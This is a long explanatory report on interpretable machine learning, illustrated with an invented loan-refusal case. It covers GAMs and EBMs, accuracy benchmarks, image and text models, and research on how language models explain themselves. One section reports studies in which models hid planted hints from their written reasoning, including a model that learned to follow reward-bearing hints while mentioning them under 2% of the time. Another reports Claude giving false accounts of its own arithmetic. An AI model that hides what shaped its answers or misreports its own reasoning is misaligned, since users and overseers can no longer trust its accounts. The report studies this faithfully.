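Suppose the bank replaces the loan formula with a GAM. It fits the GAM to the formula's scores for four equally common types of customer, with incomes of 40 or 80 and either no missed payments or two. The scores are 40 and 24 at the lower income and 80 and 48 at the higher one, with an average of 48. Customers with an income of 40 average 32, which is 16 below the overall average, and customers with two missed payments average 36, which is 12 below it. The refused applicant's score is therefore:

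| Part of the sum | Points |
|---|---|
| Average score | 48 |
| Income of 40 | −16 |
| Two missed payments | −12 |
| Total | 20 |

LIME also gave the applicant 20 points when it used a wide neighbourhood. That explanation was misleading because the bank was using the formula, which gave the true score of 24. Now that the bank uses the GAM, the table shows exactly how it reached the score, but the score itself is 4 points too low.

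The GAM makes this error because it takes off the same number of points for missed payments at every income. A pairwise term, which depends on two features at once, can correct it:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For the refused applicant, the term for income and missed payments adds 4 points and brings the score back to 24. A reader can view such a term as a heat map with one feature on each axis, but the 4 points belong to both features jointly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proves that a model with such terms generally has no unique contribution for each feature. Splitting the 4 points evenly, as the Shapley calculation does, would give −14 for income and −10 for missed payments, but the even split is again a convention.

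The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used program for training GAMs. It uses gradient boosting with very small trees that each use only one feature, and it takes the features in rotation. It then adds up the thousands of trees for each feature to form a single stepped curve. Finally, it ranks pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining error and adds the best pairs to the model.

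For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is usually the logarithm of the odds. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) works through a prediction for a Titanic passenger, using a model with a constant and three pairwise terms: −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 ≈ −1.92. This sum corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of the sum comes from the −2.012 term, which reflects the passenger's age and class.

Readable terms also let experts catch mistakes that accuracy tests miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairwise terms on pneumonia patients' records and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. With a GAM, developers can find and remove the asthma term.

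### Exact explanations that are hard to read

A curve can be exact and still be hard to interpret. In *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of GAM to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. In a GAM with smooth curves, age counted in a person's favour from about 30, and its effect grew until about 50. The EBM's curve had a similar shape but jumped at particular ages. Another type, which uses a small neural network for each feature, produced curves too jagged to plot comprehensibly without more tuning. A jump may reflect something real, such as a retirement age, or it may be an accident of the data, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

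Correlated features cause a different problem. At the invented bank from earlier, where income and missed payments always go together, the refused applicant scores 18 points below the average. A GAM can take off all 18 points for income, all 18 for missed payments, or 9 for each. All three versions predict every customer's score perfectly, so three banks with the same data could give the applicant three different explanations, each an exact account of that bank's model. This also happens with real data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives examples where different GAM algorithms led to different insights.

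A GAM can also have too many terms to inspect. The EBM version that Koike used allows five times as many pairs as features by default. For bike-rental data with 13 features, that means 13 curves and up to 65 heat maps. Koike therefore proposes a simpler model, BAM, in which each term is a single smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 terms, its error on the bike data was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the full EBM.

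*Interpretability-by-Design* offers a different compromise, called CALM, which keeps one chart per feature but allows several curves in each chart. For bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. In a model with pairwise terms, a reader would have to combine one curve with seven heat maps to find the effect of the hour.

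The researchers tested both displays on 25 people, from novices to machine learning experts. Participants answered questions about how changing the hour would affect the prediction, and got 34% right with the heat maps and 54% with the CALM curves. The researchers did not vary the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference. Both scores are low for models that researchers call interpretable. Even the 13 participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert got only 31% right with the heat maps.

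### Rudin's argument

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Rudin also disputes the usual reason for accepting this flaw, that black boxes are more accurate, and argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally when features are meaningful and the data is well prepared. An interpretable model can even end up more accurate, because developers notice errors in the data and fix them before training the next version.

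*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) repeats the argument and extends it to image recognition. It recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible.

The theoretical support comes from the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are about as accurate as the best one. Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols, the set is

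R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is a family of models, L is the error, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error that the user will accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model too. The three GAMs with different reasons for the same refusal are all in one Rashomon set, and two of them need only one feature.

Randomness in the outcomes tends to make the set larger. If many defaults result from illness or job loss, which no credit record can predict, then a complex model has little left to discover and many different models reach the same limit. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr suggested a practical sign of a large set: very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data. (A large set also means that equally good models can give one person different decisions.)

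A large set makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and when outcomes follow complex patterns with little randomness, the set may contain no simple model at all. The argument also depends on the tolerance ε. One percentage point may be fine for recommending films but unacceptable for screening scans. Finding the simple model can take a long time, as the training times for optimal trees show, and Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expert work. And a model that matched the best black box in 2019 may not match the best one in 2026. How often interpretability reduces accuracy is therefore an empirical question.

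### Comparisons on tables

The early evidence mostly favoured simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Zschech and colleagues compared five types of GAM with six other models on 12 datasets, mostly with default or recommended settings. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best GAM was never more than 0.012 behind on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. For quantities, the largest gap was again on bike rentals, where XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, had an error of 0.041, almost a third lower than the EBM's 0.060. The researchers nevertheless describe the scores as very close.

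An overlapping team then repeated the comparison with extensive tuning. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran seven GAMs and seven other models on 20 datasets, totalling 68,500 runs. They conclude only that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data, meaning that more readable models are not always less accurate. The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) also found no significant average difference between GAMs and neural networks. But most of those networks were basic, and boosted trees usually perform better on tabular data.

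Billa and colleagues ran a larger test, with 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their results help users choose among interpretable models but don't measure how much accuracy users lose by choosing one. EBMs ranked first for predicting quantities. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked second and was not significantly less accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage, but the order of the other methods varied across datasets. The researchers could not predict the best method from dataset properties such as the number of cases or features.

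The type of outcome matters in comparisons with black boxes too. Across the 24 datasets in *Interpretability-by-Design*, XGBoost beat a plain GAM on 12 of the 14 tasks that predicted a quantity but on only 5 of the 10 yes-or-no tasks. Koike's results show a similar split in the benefit of pairwise terms. In the table, lower error and higher AUC are better. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

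| Prediction | Measure | Linear model | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | Error | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| California house prices | Error | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 |
| Wine quality | Error | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Survival on the Titanic | AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| High income | AUC | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

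Pairwise terms halve the error for bike rentals, because the morning peak occurs only on working days. For income and diabetes, they improve accuracy by almost nothing, so a developer could leave them out and keep a model with one curve per feature.

The hardest test for EBMs is TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for each one it loses. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list the ratings of 99 entries, including these:

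| Method | Default settings | Tuned, several versions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | not listed |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,410 |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 |
| Linear model | 861 | 988 |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have about the same Elo rating. Tuning helps LightGBM much more, and the ratings after tuning imply that the EBM would beat it on only about 29% of datasets. The benchmark's first results, in *TabArena* (2025), showed the same pattern, with the EBM's rating rising from 1,202 to 1,292 after tuning and LightGBM's from 1,206 to 1,532. A study that leaves every program at its default settings can therefore miss an accuracy gap that appears after tuning. Elo ratings are based only on which model wins, not by how much, so they don't distinguish small losses in accuracy from large ones.

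Kumo-Tabular, at the top of the list, is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. For a new task, it takes past cases as part of its input and predicts without further training. Based on the ratings, the EBM would beat Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2% of datasets. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that readable models lose no accuracy on tables. But foundation models may also help to build readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, which uses this kind of network to produce all the curves of a GAM in a single pass.

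In credit, the gaps between leading methods are smaller than one might expect from the ratings. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best boosted trees. The study included logistic regression, which is a GAM with only straight lines, but no EBMs or other flexible GAMs. In a separate experiment with samples of 750 cases, logistic regression reached 0.673, boosted trees 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. A lender with so few records would gain almost nothing by switching from logistic regression to boosted trees, but could gain something from a foundation model.

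### When a small gap matters

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had already had a heart attack. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best of the ten models, a foundation model, had 0.8440. Adding two features that only make sense after a diagnosis, such as a previous chest scan, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. That is about 50 times the gap between the EBM and the best model, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model.

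At the screening threshold, the interpretable model, an EBM, detected about as many cases as XGBoost (84.8% versus 84.7%). Even a small gap could have mattered, because 25,108 people in this survey had had a heart attack, and a difference of one percentage point in the detection rate would amount to about 251 of them.

Average accuracy hid a larger problem, which was that the EBM detected 75.4% of heart attacks among women and 89.0% among men. Over repeated runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points for the EBM and 12.7 for XGBoost, so using the more complex model did little to narrow it. The researchers reduced the gap to about 1 point by editing the EBM's terms for sex and adjusting the constant for each group. Removing the terms for sex without that adjustment left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features still carried information about sex. Separate thresholds for women and men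 worked about as well as the full edit and also worked for XGBoost, so reducing the gap didn't require an interpretable model. The advantage of the EBM was that the researchers could see how it combined sex with age, general health and smoking.

A readable model can also do well on average and fail for people with unusual combinations of features. A GAM without pairwise terms has to give 8 am the same effect every day, although that hour raises bike rentals on working days and lowers them on days off. It will be badly wrong on some mornings, but those errors are averaged with the small ones from quiet nights, when any model does well.

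When a decision depends on a threshold, the size of an error matters less than whether it moves the score across that threshold. For example, if the GAM that replaced the loan formula has a straight income curve between 40 and 80, a customer with an income of 40 and no missed payments gets 44 points instead of 40 and receives the loan either way. A customer with an income of 52 and two missed payments gets 29.6 points instead of 31.2. The second error is less than half as large, but it turns an approval into a refusal.

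Small differences in accuracy matter to lenders because they affect many loans. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses €5,000 on each default. A better model that reduces the default rate by 0.1 percentage points would save it €500,000 a year. Baesens and colleagues point out that predictions also affect how much capital a bank must hold, how much it sets aside for losses and what interest it charges.

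Some of these purposes require an accurate estimate of the default rate as well as a correct ranking of borrowers. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, but it underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. With 100,000 loans, an error of 1.4 points means 1,400 unexpected defaults, or €7 million in losses. Lenders can correct this bias by recalibrating the model, but a comparison based only on AUC would not reveal it.

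### Images, sound and text

For images, researchers add a readable step near the end of a deep network, because a curve for each pixel would be useless to a reader. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A simpler model then predicts the species from the concepts alone. An expert who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction, but the step from pixels to concepts remains a black box.

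Koh and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. The concept model misclassified about 20% of the photographs, compared with 17% for a similar network without the bottleneck. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten concepts chosen from radiologists' assessments, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network. How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the concepts cover what the task requires.

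Concepts can also carry hidden information, because the network usually passes on probabilities rather than yes or no. If it always gives 0.91 for "yellow wing" on images of one species and 0.92 on images of another, the final step can use the second decimal to distinguish them, although a reader learns only that both have yellow wings. Training the final step separately, on the true concepts, limits such signals. In the bird experiment, this raised the error to 24%, so part of the better version's accuracy may have come from information that its explanations didn't show.

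Prototype models compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues published in 2019, adds up these similarities to score each bird species, and can display the matching patches side by side. On the same bird photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and with some networks it was more accurate. The sum gives the exact score, but the network measures similarity in its own internal representation, so a person may see two red heads where the network matched a texture. Similar methods exist for tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one of them, ProtoGate, as predicting from an example's similarity to class prototypes.

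These results support part of what Rudin and co-authors say about images, but they measure the accuracy lost by adding a readable step to a given network, not how far the result falls short of the best black box. A stricter design lost more accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the results, much like a GAM. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images, compared with about 93% for a standard network of similar design. Even this design doesn't show why a patch received its score.

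The best-known comparisons for sound also involve prototypes. AudioProtoPNet, by René Heinrich and colleagues, identifies birds by comparing parts of a recording's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time) with learned examples. Its average AUC on seven test sets was 0.90, against about 0.84 for Perch, a leading black-box model. A prototype model can therefore be highly accurate on sound, but the two systems also differed in their networks and training, so the difference of about 0.06 doesn't isolate the effect of the prototypes.

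Text is an easier case because words already have meanings. A linear model can give a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then add up the weights in a film review to classify it as positive or negative. In 2012, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning used such a model to classify about 91% of IMDb reviews correctly. By 2019, versions of BERT, a neural language model, reached about 95%, cutting the errors nearly in half. The linear model can have hundreds of thousands of weights, but a reader needs only those for the words and pairs in a review to see how the model classified it. The linear model handles irony poorly, as well as sentences whose meaning depends on words that are far apart.

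No model with only a few readable terms writes, translates or answers open questions well enough for a percentage-point comparison with large networks to mean much. Sparse or otherwise readable language models are still at the research stage, so explaining outputs on these tasks requires examining the inside of large networks or prompting the networks to explain their own outputs.

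## Can deep networks and language models account for their own outputs?

A bank can also give a language model an applicant's whole file, including letters and bank statements, and ask for a decision. A language model is a deep network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can refuse the loan and give fluent reasons in the same reply, but nothing guarantees that those reasons describe how the network arrived at the refusal. Researchers have therefore also tried to trace the computation inside such networks and to build networks that people can read.

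### Why attribution fits text poorly

Feature attributions are easiest to use on tables. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that each column of a table is a distinct variable and that column order carries no information.

Order matters in a text, and single tokens rarely mean much alone. The word "missed" usually counts against a loan applicant, but not in "I have never missed a payment". Repetition can also hide a word's effect. If a file mentions a bankruptcy in three places and any one of them is enough for a refusal, deleting one word at a time won't change the decision, so this method misses all three. The Shapley calculation gives each mention a third of the effect, but such small shares are easy to overlook in a file of thousands of tokens.

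The output is also a sequence rather than a single score. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats. Explaining a letter of 150 tokens based on a file of 2,000 therefore takes 150 attributions. Each gives a number to every token in the file and in the part of the letter already written, which makes 311,175 numbers in total. A programmer can get a single list by explaining the probability of the whole letter, but that probability also depends on whether the letter uses "declined" or "refused", which makes no difference to the applicant. If the programmer instead explains only the word that states the decision, and the model has already written "The debts are too high", the attribution may simply give that sentence most of the weight, and the applicant still doesn't know what led the model to write it.

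### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can also ask for a justification afterwards. Researchers test these explanations by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples. In one version, the correct answer to every example was (A), which made the models choose (A) more often. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

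In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where the hints pointed to wrong answers that earned full reward. It learned to follow the hints almost every time but, in most of the tasks, mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

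### Results for models of 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), including several flagships from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of five written hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

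| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models were not consistently better. The study covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how often the strongest commercial models mention such hints.

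These rates are higher than Anthropic's from 2025, but that doesn't prove that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in this one, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rate also depends on the counting method. For the professor hint, it was 97.3% instead of 53.9% when a program searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to language models, probably because the reasoning often named the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent analysis.

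Even when a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint, its final answer may not mention it. A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, an applicant who receives only the final letter gets less information than the reasoning contains.

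### Omissions and false accounts

An account that leaves out a hint that influenced the output is incomplete, but the rest of it may be true. Suppose a language model writes that it refused a loan because of a low income and two missed payments. Both may have counted, even if the tone of the applicant's letter did too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for the hint's wording can mislead because a model may also mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, but it helps the applicant little if the omitted factor would have given grounds for a complaint.

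Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps did not determine it. According to Young, the dependence varied substantially from task to task in such experiments on Claude models.

The explanation a language model gives after answering can be false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got 95. The model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found no such procedure. One group of internal patterns estimated the sum at about 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from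 texts written by people, but developed its own method of adding separately during training.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal states that Claude can report on and use for reasoning, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. An account based only on the reportable states would leave out the automatic processing.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

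A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do in other cases. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a 2023 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and the more convincing ones were no more reliable.

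A refused loan applicant needs to know which change would reverse the decision. In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models to alter the facts of a case so that the models' own predictions would change. The models usually proposed alterations that worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible alteration, they usually proposed one that was too small to work. An applicant who made the smaller change could therefore still be refused.

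Lindsey and colleagues changed the inputs to show that Claude had reported a calculation it didn't perform. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily do, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the result was 4. In its reasoning, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the researchers traced this number to dividing 4 by 5. When they suggested other results, Claude's reasoning ended at those instead. For the square root of 64, which Claude can calculate, the answer was 8 whatever they suggested.

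As with any other model, a bank can also test a particular change directly, for example by removing one missed payment from the file and running the model again. With a language model, it may have to repeat the test several times because the answers can vary.

### Tracing the computation

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron usually plays a part in several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by building a more readable substitute for part of the network:

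1. Train a substitute for the network's blocks of neurons. Its units are called sparse features, and they are internal patterns, not inputs such as income. Training penalises both inaccurate copying and the use of many features at once. In the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical token.
2. Label the features by looking at the texts that activate them most, for instance texts about Texas.
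3. Put the substitute into the network in place of the neurons. The result is the replacement model.
4. For the prompt in question, add back everything the substitute got wrong, in the form of "error nodes". Also keep the original attention patterns, which determine what earlier tokens the network draws on. The model now gives exactly the original output.
5. Draw an attribution graph, with arrows leading from the input tokens through the active features to the output.
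6. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the weight of the connection. To take invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". If a "capital" feature contributes another 2, the total is 3.5. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold the attention patterns and a few other parts of the network fixed.

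### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together, these features activate others that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the network combines a two-step inference with a shortcut.

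A graph is only a hypothesis about the original network, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing the activity of features in the original network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph predicted each result, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

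The researchers also traced a medical case, in which a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits the main alternative diagnosis. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the graph didn't show whether the model had compared diagnoses.

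### What the graphs leave out

The researchers chose these examples from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the work takes a few hours per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph also explains just one token of the output. At two hours per graph, explaining a 150-token refusal letter would take 300 hours.

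The error nodes show how much the method fails to explain. In a representative graph, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The rest began in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. On prompts chosen to leave out the easiest predictions, the best replacement model for a small 18-layer network, run without error nodes, predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes similar circuits in which the part that researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 matches the full model.

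Some graphs leave out the main reason for an output. Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, but the graph showed only that it chose option B because B was marked internally as correct. The graph didn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as the right year, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When a request for malicious software used scrambled spelling, the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused it, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

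### Later progress in tracing

In July 2025, an update from Anthropic's researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread extended the graphs to include attention. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had already announced free software for tracing open-weight models. Outsiders can use it on models they can download, but not on those they can only query.

Labelling the graphs has become much cheaper. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group and name the features, which can take a researcher one to two hours. This cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a larger one, excluding the cost of training the substitute network. The software found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known method. The tests used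 only one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) grouped features by fixed rules instead. They tested the groups with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the groups did better than random ones.

The unexplained part has proved harder to reduce. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) describes an improved substitute that traces 61.7% of the influence back to the prompt, compared with 57.7% for a simpler design with the same number of active features. More than a third of the influence still begins in error nodes. These figures depend on the model and prompts, so they don't measure progress since 2025.

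In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate internal states into sentences instead of building a graph. One copy of the language model turns an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into text. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers.

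The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the texts suggested that the network was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts were in English but the replies were still in other languages.

But the texts contain many false details. One named a Korean chronicle that did not appear in the passage the model was reading. The researchers trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. When they changed a planned rhyme in one text from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the change back into the network, the poem changed only about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every internal state.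 At 200 tokens per state, reading one state for every token of a 2,000-token loan file would require generating 400,000 tokens.

### Building readable language models

Researchers can train a network with fewer connections instead of trying to decode a densely connected one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform a given task.

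One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow the whole circuit. One neuron detects the quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the text. Averaged over several such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. Removing the circuit but leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the network depended on it.

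The researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many. Building a readable competitor to current language models would therefore take much more than accepting a slightly lower score, which is often enough for credit data.

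*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret many of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary networks, but says the sparse models retain only "some" language ability. Seet and colleagues discuss another design, which penalises long connections during training so that related neurons end up close together. This design made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

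OpenAI's researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states at each layer. If this worked for large models, a company could keep its capable model and use the sparse one to study particular behaviours. The results are preliminary, and the explanations would again be only as faithful as the translation.

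### Truth, cost and readability

The approaches have nearly opposite strengths.

| Approach | Truth to the model | Cost of an explanation | Readability for a layperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Often omits what changed the answer; sometimes false | Typically about 800 to 3,800 tokens in Young's test | High |
| Attribution graphs | Tested by intervention, but incomplete; useful for about a quarter of prompts in 2025 | Hours of expert work per output token, or under a dollar with automatic labels | Low without an expert's summary |
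| Internal states as text | Themes more reliable than details | Hundreds of tokens per internal state | High, but with false details |
| Weight-sparse models | High for the simple tasks studied | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the model itself | Low; a small circuit still needs a technical explanation |

Only written reasoning is cheap and readable enough to accompany every loan refusal, but it is also the kind of explanation a company can least safely accept without checking. Tracing makes more sense for a developer investigating a recurring fault, who can choose the prompts and repeat the experiments. An applicant disputing a single refusal can't count on it being among the quarter of cases where tracing works.

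A bank can sometimes avoid the problem by not letting the language model make the decision. Young describes a method by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer. For the loan applicant, the language model would extract an income of 40 and two missed payments from the file, and the formula would turn these into a score of 24. The applicant could check both numbers and redo the arithmetic, but not see how the language model found the numbers in the file. The method doesn't work for open-ended judgments that nobody knows how to write as a program.

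## Do explanations help people check, change or challenge a decision?

A faithful explanation of a loan refusal is only useful if someone can act on it. A loan officer may want to check the model's recommendation before signing the letter. The applicant may want to get a better result next time or to have the bank withdraw this refusal. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help people check a model. Work on changing and challenging decisions relies more on proofs and worked examples.

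### Spotting a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some also saw the linear formula behind them, and others did not. The formula used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight.

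People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though copying the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included apartments that the model got badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

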